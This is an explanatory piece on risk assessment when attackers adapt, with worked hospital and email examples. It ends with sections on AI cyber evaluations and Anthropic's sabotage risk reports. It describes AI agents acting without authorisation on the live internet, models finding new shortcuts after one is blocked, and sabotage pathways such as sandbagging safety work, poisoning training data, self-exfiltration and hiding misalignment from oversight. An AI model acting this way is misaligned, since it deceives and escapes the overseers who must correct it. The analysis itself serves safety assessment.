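*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five members of the review committee, illustrated the objection with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given a small probability to terrorists choosing the World Trade Center and another to their using planes, and multiplying the two would have made the risk seem insignificant. But any single plot should get a small probability when there are thousands of possible targets, and the plots can still add up to a large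 risk. A more serious problem is that when the government protects one target, the method leaves the probabilities for the others unchanged.

DHS (2008) replied that its experts had discussed terrorists' aims and decision-making before giving their estimates, so the probabilities already reflected an intelligent opponent. It also argued that the council's alternatives amounted to planning for the worst case, because they assumed that terrorists know which attack would do the most damage, which even the government's models can't always predict.

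Barry Ezell and colleagues, who included the manager of the DHS assessment, defended the approach in a 2010 article. They argued that every probability depends on what the assessor knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from natural disasters or engineering failures in this respect. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered with a series of invented examples. (Brown had served on the council's committee, so neither side was a neutral referee.)

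In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. The attacker therefore uses the third, and the attacks the experts thought most likely never happen. Another attacker might use whichever attack the experts think is most likely to succeed. The experts' prediction would then be correct even if they had picked that attack at random.

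Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may still learn things that the defender doesn't know. Suppose attack A has a 30% chance of working and attack B 60%, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can cut the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or the deaths from each to 200,000. Since B looks better for the attacker, a conventional analysis predicts B and puts the whole budget there. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and falls back on A if it won't. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

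- Defending only B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- Defending both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

If the attacker can't learn much in advance, defending only B is the right choice.

An attacker who can investigate both attacks thoroughly will sometimes give up, so Brown and Cox conclude that the defender's risk is lowest in this case. That is true of the number of attacks but not of the harm. An attacker with no extra information always tries B and succeeds 60% of the time. One who knows in advance what will work attacks 72% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.4) and always succeeds, so the harm occurs 72% of the time instead of 60%.

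Their last example shows how past data can point to the wrong safeguard:

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Less skilled attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with B. A looks more dangerous in the top row only because skilled attackers mostly chose it, so a defender who sees only that row will protect against A. If the new defences pushed every attacker to B and these success rates held, the overall rate would rise from 29% to 49%. The example shows that a safeguard can backfire, but an analyst working with real data should be cautious about the 91%, because it comes from only 11 attacks and skilled attackers may have tried B only when conditions were ideal.

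Ezell objected that toy examples don't show that other methods would work for a full terrorism assessment. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They also argued that analysts can't account for things that terrorists know and analysts don't.

Both sides conceded several points. The council said DHS had made an important contribution by setting out the stages of an attack, and recommended other models "in addition to" event trees. It also accepted that perhaps none of its alternatives would be adequate alone. DHS agreed that these alternatives were worth exploring and that its intelligence about terrorists was incomplete. Ezell said the 2010 article had already identified the limitations Brown and Cox described. Brown and Cox accept the conventional method for random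 hazards, and say its usefulness depends on how analysts apply it.

The two positions are closer than they sound. For a safeguard *d*, the chance that an attack succeeds is

*P*(success | *d*) = Σ *P*(route *i* | *d*) × *P*(success on route *i* | *d*)

where Σ means adding up over all the routes. The mistake is to update only the second factor. Experts may be able to say how attackers behave under today's defences, but somebody has to ask them again for each safeguard under consideration. If DHS did that, most of the council's objection would disappear, though its experts would then be predicting how terrorists respond, which is what the council wanted. They could still be wrong about what terrorists know.

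The argument now matters for AI too. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), leading developers and government AI institutes treat a major terrorist attack that uses AI as a credible concern.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

The chapter on alternatives in the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes several ways to calculate the attacker's choice as part of the analysis. The simplest is to turn the event tree into a decision tree. Chance events keep their probabilities, but each of the attacker's decisions is set to the option with the highest expected damage.

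A more elaborate version has three stages. The defender chooses visible defences *d*, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack *a*, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever response *m* those defences allow. The best defence is the one that solves

min over *d* of [ max over *a* of ( min over *m* of damage(*d*, *a*, *m*) ) ]

A third model repeatedly draws the uncertain damage figures at random and counts how often each defence is best. This helps the defender notice an attack that is almost as bad as the worst one.

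The council also recommends red-team tests as a fairly cheap way to find out what the defenders have overlooked, although the tests don't show how to divide a budget between defences. The tests are useful before the modelling, because modelled attackers can only switch to routes that somebody has listed.

DHS was right that these models can overestimate attackers. One remedy is to use the damage attackers expect instead of the damage an attack would really do, although DHS doubted that anyone has the data for this. Brown and Cox suggest considering every set of probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. For the company with the email filter, that means calculating the expected loss if no attackers switch, if all of them do, and for the shares in between.

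The cyber risk models of Murray and colleagues include a separate number of attackers for each scenario. Anyone using these models to choose a safeguard would need to estimate how many of the attackers it deters would switch to another scenario.

### Protecting the steps that routes share

Attackers can't avoid a safeguard by switching routes if every route passes through it. In the example, criminals who get into the company's network by either route must still copy the data out. Suppose they get in 60% of the time by email and 40% by software, and then succeed in copying the data half the time, which gives the original 30% and 20%. A control on copying could cut the chance of copying the data from a half to a quarter. Assume the control costs the same as the filter, and that an attacker who tries both routes has an independent chance of getting in by each but only one chance to copy the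 data.

| | Email | Software | If the 80–20 split stays | If attackers pick the better route | If attackers try both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new safeguard | 30% | 20% | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Email filter | 5% | 20% | 8% | 20% | 23% |
| Control on copying | 15% | 10% | 14% | 15% | 19% |

The filter is better if the split of attackers between routes is fixed, but the control is better against attackers who pick the better route or try both. The control also leaves email as the better route, so it gives nobody a new reason to switch. Attackers succeed less often with the filter than with the control only if fewer than half of the email attackers switch. The company can look for evidence of how many would switch, such as what attackers did after it or similar companies improved their defences.

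It is therefore worth comparing safeguards both by the usual estimate and by the best route each leaves open to attackers. If the same safeguard comes out ahead on both, assessors can choose it without predicting how attackers will behave. They need that prediction only when the two comparisons favor different safeguards.

Analysts should also judge which pathway is best from the attacker's point of view. Suppose an email attack costs $1,000 to attempt and a software attack $2,000. Before any safeguard, each success costs an average of about $3,300 by email and $10,000 by software, which might explain why most attackers preferred email. The cheapest success costs $10,000 with the filter but only about $6,700 with the control on copying, so the filter is better against criminals who have a limited budget and can attack many times. The control is better against someone who gets only one attempt.

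The National Academies chapter similarly distinguishes defences that reduce the damage from every kind of attack, such as recovery plans, from those that may only move the attack. Better protection against hijacking, for example, may lead terrorists to bomb planes instead. The chapter also describes how the bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 entered the airline network in Malta, where an airline had minimal security. The bag changed planes in Frankfurt and London, but nobody inspected it at either airport because staff at each assumed it had been inspected in Malta. Stricter checks on passengers boarding in London would not have stopped the bomb, but checking transferred bags there would have protected the flight wherever the bomb had entered the network.

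In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for bottlenecks in cyberattacks. They started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack. They then used records of past breaches and interviews with experts to estimate which stages take attackers the most time, effort and expertise. They reasoned that AI increases the danger most when it makes one of these stages quick and easy.

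To measure this, Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges related to the costly stages. It solved 11, including 1 of the 12 hardest. They judged that AI at the time mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more often. Models have improved a lot since then, so the result is out of date, but the method is still useful. Rodriguez and colleagues compare it to the way economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. Defenders can similarly track how much each new model lowers the cost of a representative set of attacks.

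They expect attackers to adapt as costs change, so the split between routes can shift even when the defender does nothing. If AI raised the success rate of software attacks from 20% to 40%, criminals would have a reason to switch from email to software attacks, and the company's old 80–20 split would be wrong even before it bought any safeguards.

A costly stage may not be the best one to protect if it occurs in only one type of attack, because criminals can choose another type. Defenders who use this method should give priority to costly stages that recur across several types. Rodriguez and colleagues also propose judging a defence by how much it raises attackers' costs, which works best if the defender considers the cheapest attack still available.

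### AI systems that find another way

An AI agent that works towards a goal can use decision rules and respond to a risk assessment. Brown and Cox wrote in 2011 that engineered systems do neither, which was a reasonable generalisation about pumps and valves. Jackson and colleagues point out that the standard cybersecurity frameworks were built around human attackers and don't account for AI systems that act as attackers.

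An agent can switch pathways without bad intentions. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to book a patient's scan for this week. If the usual clinic is full, the agent may book another clinic that turns out to lack the right equipment. An assessor who had counted such mistakes while the usual clinic had free appointments would have found hardly any. The developer can't simply remove the agent's persistence, because it also makes the agent useful.

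The reasoning about attackers also applies to an AI system if it can tell that one route has failed, has other routes available and keeps working towards the same result. A system that can act on more of the world has more routes. Assessors of such a system should ask which harmful route would be easiest once the new safeguard is in place, and give priority to protections that cover many routes, such as limits on what the system can change or spend.

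Attackers may switch pathways when one is blocked, but this doesn't happen with ordinary errors. The hospital's drafting assistant sometimes calculates a dose wrongly, but not on purpose, so catching more of those errors at the pharmacy won't lead it to cause them in another way. Clinicians may still become less careful because of the new check, but the assessors don't need to assume that errors will shift to wherever the safeguards are weakest.

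Training is a less clear case. If a developer rewards a model for passing tests and then blocks one shortcut, further training may produce another, even if the model has no lasting goal of its own. After each repair, the developer should therefore measure all the related failures again, not just the one it fixed.

Assessors can often find out whether a system switches pathways without deciding whether it wants anything. In a safe test environment, they can close one pathway and measure how often the system still reaches the same result. If the rate falls by as much as the closed pathway used to contribute, they have little reason to model switching for that task. If it falls by much less, they should stop treating the pathways' frequencies as independent. A hospital may need both methods, using fixed frequencies for wrong doses and the easiest remaining pathway for a thief who wants its opioids.

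## Deciding when to build a safeguard

The hospital has ranked its pathways and safeguards by today's likelihoods. But it can't just build the safeguards in that order, because the likelihood of some pathways is rising faster than that of others, and some safeguards take longer to build.

Pathway C causes only 3 wrong doses per million orders, fewer than A or B. But suppose the hospital connects more departments to the ordering software every quarter, and each one brings its own units and drug codes for the link to translate. The share of orders that the link alters then doubles each quarter, and Pathway C doubles with it. (These growth figures are invented, like the rest of the example.)

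| Wrong doses per million orders | Now | In 3 months | In 6 months | In 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the model errs | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B: the record is wrong | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C: the link alters the order | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

Automatically comparing the order the clinician signed with the order the pharmacy received would prevent most of the harm from Pathway C. Suppose this check takes nine months to build. If the hospital starts now, the check will be ready soon after C overtakes B. If it waits until C ranks first, C's likelihood will double three more times during the work, from 20 to 160 per million.

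### The starting rule

Work on a safeguard should begin when

time until the pathway becomes intolerable ≤ building time + margin

If the likelihood doubles at a steady pace, the time on the left is

doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ likelihood now)

Suppose the hospital's board will tolerate at most 25 wrong doses per million from any one pathway. Pathway C is log₂(25/3) = 3.06 doublings away from that limit, or about 9.2 months. The comparison takes nine months to build, so the hospital has to start now if it wants even a week's margin, although C ranks last.

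The rule gives the latest safe time to start building a safeguard. Pathway B is steady at 20 and will never reach the limit, but verifying the records may still be worth its cost today. If the hospital can't afford to do everything at once, it should weigh how many wrong doses each delay would allow. Delaying record verification allows about the same number every month, while delaying the comparison allows more each month.

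The margin has to cover late delivery and errors in the growth estimate. If Pathway C doubles every two months, it will reach the limit in about six months, and the hospital is already three months late. If it doubles every four months, the hospital has about a year before it reaches the limit. Starting too early ties up money and may produce a safeguard for a system that has since changed. The hospital can reduce both problems by paying for the design now and deciding about the rest when it knows more about how fast the pathway is growing.

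The assessors should also ask what is driving the growth and when it will stop. If the hospital will finish connecting its departments in six months, Pathway C will probably level off near 12 and never reach the limit. Assessors who extend the curve without counting the remaining departments would wrongly conclude that the project is urgent.

The hospital can also delay the risk with the new pharmacy check, which halves the likelihood of Pathway C. Because that likelihood doubles every three months, the check gains only three months. Safeguards like this rarely solve the problem of a fast-growing pathway by themselves. Connecting departments more slowly would reduce the growth rate.

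### Warning thresholds

A *warning threshold* is a measured level at which work on a safeguard must begin. It has to be far enough below the limit to leave time for the work:

warning threshold = limit ÷ 2^((building time + margin) ÷ doubling time)

The safeguard for Pathway C takes nine months to build, and the margin adds three more. The rate of wrong doses doubles every three months, so it would double four times over that year. The threshold is therefore 25/16, or about 1.6 wrong doses per million, which Pathway C passed nearly three months ago.

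Nobody at the hospital would have noticed, because at 50,000 orders a quarter, 1.6 wrong doses per million orders means about one in three years. Even altered orders, most of which the pharmacist catches, would turn up only about once a year. The hospital needs an indicator that is easy to measure and changes well before the harm does. The number of connected departments is a good one, because the hospital plans those connections months ahead.

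The leading AI developers similarly use a model's capabilities to decide when it needs safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches Critical if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

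These levels determine when safeguards must be in place. A developer also needs an earlier threshold for starting to build them, as events in August 2026 show. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on evaluations from the previous few days, the company could not rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming model, Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many other uses of Astra that did not yet meet the new security standard. OpenAI took these steps in response to both the Astra finding and a separate security incident involving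 its agents and the company Hugging Face.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Part of the cost is ongoing, because monitoring takes, by its estimate, about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. OpenAI had only a few days of warning and the security work took weeks, so it had to slow the growth. The hospital could do the same by connecting no more departments. A pause affects only what the developer controls, so it would not have slowed the progress of other companies' models.

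On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical level, making it the company's first model to do so. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still writing a framework for doing this. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had grouped safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and protections against misuse when the model is available to the public. Requiring safeguards earlier leaves less time to build them, so the warning thresholds have to move earlier too.

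Capability levels are also imperfect warnings. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined the first version of Anthropic's framework, which required a new evaluation each time the computing power used in training grew fourfold. A model can cross a threshold just after one test and go undetected until the next, so the safety margin has to cover that interval. Kasirzadeh also pointed out that several models could each stay below a threshold but be dangerous in combination. She argued for a larger buffer, so that developers would apply stricter safeguards at lower levels of estimated risk.

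Touzet and colleagues propose a threshold for risk itself. Developers would model the likelihood and severity of harm, and regulators would compare the results with limits set beforehand. This measure is closer to what a regulator cares about, but estimating risk takes longer than running a capability test. A sensible compromise is to set the limit in terms of harm, then work out which test result should prompt work on a safeguard.

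### How fast one step can change

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can take over simulated company networks. In its tests, the chance of success rose from about zero to near certainty within a year, even though the networks became harder to take over.

| Simulated network | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: small and weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
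| The Last Ones | A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: stronger security | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The April result, reported in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, was the first time any model had completed the small network, which has 32 steps and would take people an estimated 20 hours. The institute then built harder networks. On 1 December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved the hardest network in every completed run. Unlike the small network, the hardest one had no deliberately planted way in.

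The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these results don't describe what the public versions will do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders, and that it was smaller than most corporate networks. The models had no internet access or login credentials, but a setup error gave them more access at the start than the institute intended, so in effect they began as an attacker who already had a foothold.

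The tests therefore measure one step of a pathway, moving from a foothold to control of a network with no active defenders. An assessor should raise the probability of that step sharply, but still has to estimate the chance that an attacker gets the foothold, gets past the model's safeguards and escapes notice. A company that relied on the attack being too difficult now depends much more on those other barriers.

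The exact rates are also somewhat uncertain because there were few runs. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt on the same network, so the rate very likely rose steeply between successive models.

One reason for such jumps is that a long attack fails if any necessary step fails. Suppose all 32 steps are necessary and independent, and the model has the same chance of success at each:

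| Success at each step | Success at all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96% | 27% |
| 99.5% | 85% |

A developer gets earlier warning by tracking how many steps a model completes than by counting only complete successes, which will be rare until the model is good at every step. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had averaged 16 without finishing.

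Other tests of the same models show smaller jumps. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on the easiest level of one set of hacking challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra. On hard challenges it rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any at the top level. A forecast of growth therefore depends a good deal on the choice of test, so using several tests of different difficulty is safer than using one.

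The institute has also measured growth over a longer period, by the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. Length means how long the task would take a human expert. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on beat that trend too, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

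A developer could tie a warning threshold to the length of tasks models can do, although task length is not a likelihood. Suppose a safeguard takes two years to build and must be ready when models can do tasks 16 times as long as today's, which is four doublings. If task length doubles every 8 months, the developer has 32 months, eight more than it needs. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the developer has about 19 months and is already about five months late.

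Newer models soon departed from the trend behind the February estimate, even though that estimate had stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. The institute cautions that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and that its longest tasks had become too easy to measure the newest models well. Developers should base their margins on how far off earlier forecasts were, because those errors are usually larger than the statistical error of the latest forecast.

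Tests take time to build too. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the institute spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer, but models solved it the first time the institute used it. If a developer's warning threshold depends on a test that doesn't exist yet, the developer should include the time to build it in the lead time.

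### When to measure before spending

Better estimates cost money and use up lead time, so assessors should ask whether a measurement could change what they do. The hospital is unsure whether Pathway B causes 20 wrong doses per million or only 2. With $500,000 to spend, it doesn't need to know, because the pharmacy check removes more either way:

| | Removed if B is 20 | Removed if B is 2 |
|---|---|---|
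| New pharmacy check | 19 | 5.5 |
| More accurate model and record verification | 17.5 | 4 |

If the hospital has only $300,000, an audit of the records could be worth its cost, because the hospital must then choose between record verification, for $300,000, and the more accurate model, for $200,000. Verification removes 15 wrong doses per million if B is 20 but only 1.5 if B is 2, while the model removes 2.5 either way.

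The *value of information* is the average result of choosing after learning the answer, minus the average result of the best choice without it:

value of information = E[max over *a* of *U*(*a*, *θ*)] − max over *a* of E[*U*(*a*, *θ*)]

Here *a* is the choice, *θ* is the unknown quantity, *U* is the net benefit and E means the average over the possible values of *θ*. Suppose the two values of B are equally likely, the safeguard will last for a million orders, and the board would pay $80,000 to avoid one wrong dose. Verification has a net benefit of $900,000 if B is 20 and loses $180,000 if B is 2, for an average of $360,000. The model breaks even in both cases. If the hospital knew B, it would buy verification when B is 20 and break even when B is 2, for an average of $450,000. A perfect audit is therefore worth the difference, $90,000, and a real one somewhat less. Checking a few thousand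 records should cost far less than that.

The calculation leaves out the added risk from waiting. Pathway C would double during a three-month study, before anyone began to build a safeguard. For a fast-growing pathway, it is often better to start the safeguard while still measuring, and to stop building if the measurements are reassuring.

### Revising an estimate

Once the assistant is in use, the hospital should update its estimates as evidence comes in. Touzet and colleagues recommend revising risk models using evaluations, incidents and red-team results, and Jackson and colleagues describe Bayesian updating as one way to do this. The assessors express their earlier beliefs as a probability distribution, called a *prior*, and combine it with the new data.

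For rare events, a convenient prior is the gamma distribution. It needs two numbers, a mean and a shape, where a higher shape means more confidence. Suppose the assessors give Pathway B a mean of 20 per million and a shape of 2. That is equivalent to having already seen 2 wrong doses in 100,000 orders, since 2/100,000 is 20 per million. The hospital then processes 200,000 orders, and one wrong dose reaches a patient by Pathway B. The new mean is

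(2 + 1) ÷ (100,000 + 200,000) = 10 per million

The estimate halves even though a patient received a wrong dose. At 20 per million, the hospital should have expected four such doses in 200,000 orders, and only one occurred. People often raise their estimates after any accident, and doing this calculation helps them avoid that. The 90% range also narrows, from 4–47 per million to 3–21 per million.

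The result depends on how much the assessors trusted their first estimate. With the same mean but a shape of 20, the prior would count as a million orders of experience, and the new mean would be 21/1,200,000, or 17.5 per million. They should choose the shape before they see the data, because choosing it afterwards would let them get almost any answer they wanted.

The estimate also depends on how often staff notice the harm. If they detect only half of the wrong doses, 200,000 orders provide as much evidence as 100,000 would with perfect detection, and the new mean is 3/200,000, or 15 per million.

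For a growing pathway, old orders are weaker evidence than new ones. When the hospital found no altered orders in 200,000, the rule of three put the upper bound at 15 per million. But suppose those orders were spread evenly over a year in which the rate doubled every quarter. An order from the previous quarter then had half the present chance of being altered, one from the quarter before that had a quarter, and so on. The evidence about the latest quarter's rate is worth

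50,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 93,750 orders

and the upper bound becomes 32 per million, more than twice as high. An update to the AI model raises a similar problem for Pathway A. The old count is still a reasonable starting point, but the assessors should lower the shape to reflect the change.

### Learning from near misses

Nuclear regulators can't wait for meltdowns before updating their risk estimates. In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began its accident sequence precursor programme, which assesses how close events at reactors came to damaging the core. An event from September 1977 shows why this is useful. A relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the open valve in time. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted about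 half of the core.

The analysts start with a risk model of the plant. They mark whatever failed in the event as failed, but keep the usual probability of failure for whatever worked, because it might not have worked on another day. They then use the model to calculate the probability that the event would have ended in core damage. The Commission counts an event as a precursor if that probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

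They treat broken equipment similarly, by calculating how much the chance of core damage rose while it was out of order. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Nothing had burst, but the analysts put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

The hospital can do the same with its own near misses. Suppose that 40 of 200,000 orders in a year come from wrong records, as Pathway B's original numbers imply:

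| Who stopped the error | Number of orders | Chance that such an event ends in harm |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician | 20 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| The pharmacist | 16 | 0.2 |
| Nobody | 4 | 1 |

An error that only the pharmacist caught came twice as close to causing harm as one the clinician caught, so the hospital should investigate it first. A barrier's failure can also count as a near miss. If the pharmacist's check stopped working for 1,000 orders, the expected number of wrong doses would rise by about 0.18, even if no patient was harmed.

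To estimate the yearly harm, the assessors should score every event from its first error, which gives 40 × 0.1 = 4 expected wrong doses. Adding up the scores that depend on how far each error got gives 2 + 3.2 + 4 = 9.2, which is too high because it counts the chance that the clinician fails twice. The scores for errors that got further already assume that the clinician failed, while the scores for the others still include the chance of that failure.

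An AI near miss is most useful when somebody also recorded how many times it could have happened. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that, in a test on 28 July 2026, the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs (8%), an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. An analyst could use that rate for the first step of a pathway, though only for similar models doing similar tasks, and would then ask what else had to fail before somebody suffered serious damage, and how likely each failure was.

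That second part is much harder for AI than for reactors. The Commission has a risk model for each plant and requires plants to report certain events, while AI developers have no agreed risk model for assessing an event. A barrier may also have worked for a reason that won't recur, such as an agent giving up on a task that its successor could finish. The analyst should then use the barrier's expected failure rate with the newer agent.

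Developers could still begin by collecting the counts. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. If it published the number of serious alerts, the number of runs, and which barrier stopped each incident, outsiders could see whether near misses were getting closer to harm from one model to the next.

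## Judging a finished assessment

Near-miss counts would help outsiders judge an AI developer's risk estimates, but for now outsiders mostly get only a finished document. Reviewers can't wait for a catastrophe to prove it right or wrong, but they can check whether the list of pathways is complete, whether the argument combines them properly, and whether any step in the argument has already failed in practice. Anthropic's risk reports are good examples to review this way because they name specific pathways and outsiders have examined them closely.

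### What Anthropic gives for each pathway

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. "Sabotage" here means harmful actions that a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes six months of work that drew on hundreds of people.

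The pilot names nine pathways. In two of them, a model could do safety research with less than full effort or deliberately spoil it. In two more, it could help future misaligned models by leaving weaknesses in code or changing training data. It could also escape the company's control, either by copying itself elsewhere or by running inside the company without permission. Another two pathways involve undermining research at another AI developer or decisions in a government. In the last, the model leaks secrets to hurt its developer.

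For each pathway, Anthropic (2025) describes how much reassurance comes from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, the company's ability to detect and respond to trouble, and anything particular to that pathway. It gives no probabilities, because the people involved didn't think they understood the pathways well enough to agree on any.

Readers of the pilot learn which barriers apply to which pathway. The evidence that Opus 4 couldn't carry out a long plan reliably and in secret was stronger than the evidence that it wouldn't commit a single harmful act. That is a reason to add safeguards for whatever a single bad action could damage. But Anthropic describes several of the pathways as having similarly low risk, so a manager with money for one more protection can't tell from the pilot whether to spend it on checking code or on checking training data.

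Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, listed eight pathways and no longer included leaks. In the pilot, leaks were judged the hardest pathway to rule out, but also the furthest from a catastrophe. Dropping them is defensible if only catastrophes count. Still, anyone comparing two editions of an assessment should check for missing entries, since a total can fall simply because an entry was removed.

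The harm is also hard to estimate, because it depends on how likely a catastrophe already is. The February report gives priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the likelihood is 2% without sabotage and 3% with it, and that one pathway has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. That pathway adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of catastrophe. If a second reader puts the likelihood without sabotage at 20%, and sabotage still raises it by half, the pathway adds ten times as much. The two readers could agree that the pathway is very unlikely to succeed and still disagree tenfold about how much it matters.

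Anthropic also discusses both the risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models and the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. The added risk can shrink merely because competitors become more dangerous, so a reviewer should check which risk a rating describes.

The overall ratings for this kind of risk are words:

| Date | Main model | Rating |
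|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2" | Low |

Verbal ratings often show the direction of a change but not its size, as when Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk in April. The summary of the document that accompanied Mythos 5 described the alignment risk as "low", while the body described it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary in June, but seven weeks later its considered rating was also "low".

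### How the August 2026 report divides the risk

Anthropic published the next edition, a 186-page document, on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It covers the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

The argument in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) begins by dividing the total:

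total risk = covered pathways + other pathways + deliberately engineered misalignment

The covered pathways are the same eight as in February, and "other pathways" are any that aren't on that list. The first two parts cover misalignment that arises naturally during training. The third covers cases where a person or an AI makes a model misaligned on purpose.

Anthropic then splits the covered risk into misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that is pervasive (it would appear across a broad range of situations), and unknown misalignment that depends on context. For each kind,

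risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

Put into those terms, the report's claims look like this:

| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | Expected harm | Will the company mitigate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
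| Unknown and context-dependent | Rated together with the harm | Low | Likely |

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, Zvi Mowshowitz calls these equations accounting identities, which are true but not obviously useful when nobody can measure the terms. They do help a reviewer find gaps. For example, nothing in the table limits the harm from pervasive misalignment, so that row depends entirely on the other two factors.

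Readers can also use the equations to check whether the ratings are consistent, because a sum of risks can't be smaller than its largest part. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, so the total must be at least low, whatever the eight pathways contribute. Mowshowitz noticed this, and it is hard to reconcile with the report's statement that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low".

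Anthropic gives a different reason for the rise, citing recent cybersecurity incidents and the greater uncertainty that followed, and presents "low" as the cautious choice. In effect, the company added a margin for doubt about the argument as a whole. That is a reasonable response to a surprise. Similarly, the hospital's assessors should raise the probability they reserve for unlisted pathways when a wrong dose arrives by an unexpected route. A numerical estimate would also have shown readers how large Anthropic's margin was.

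### One claim under many others

The most important claim in the August report is the first, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Many of the later claims infer that a certain kind of misalignment is probably absent because nobody has observed it. That inference works only if the model couldn't have hidden the misalignment. Anthropic accepts that several other claims would fail if the first one did.

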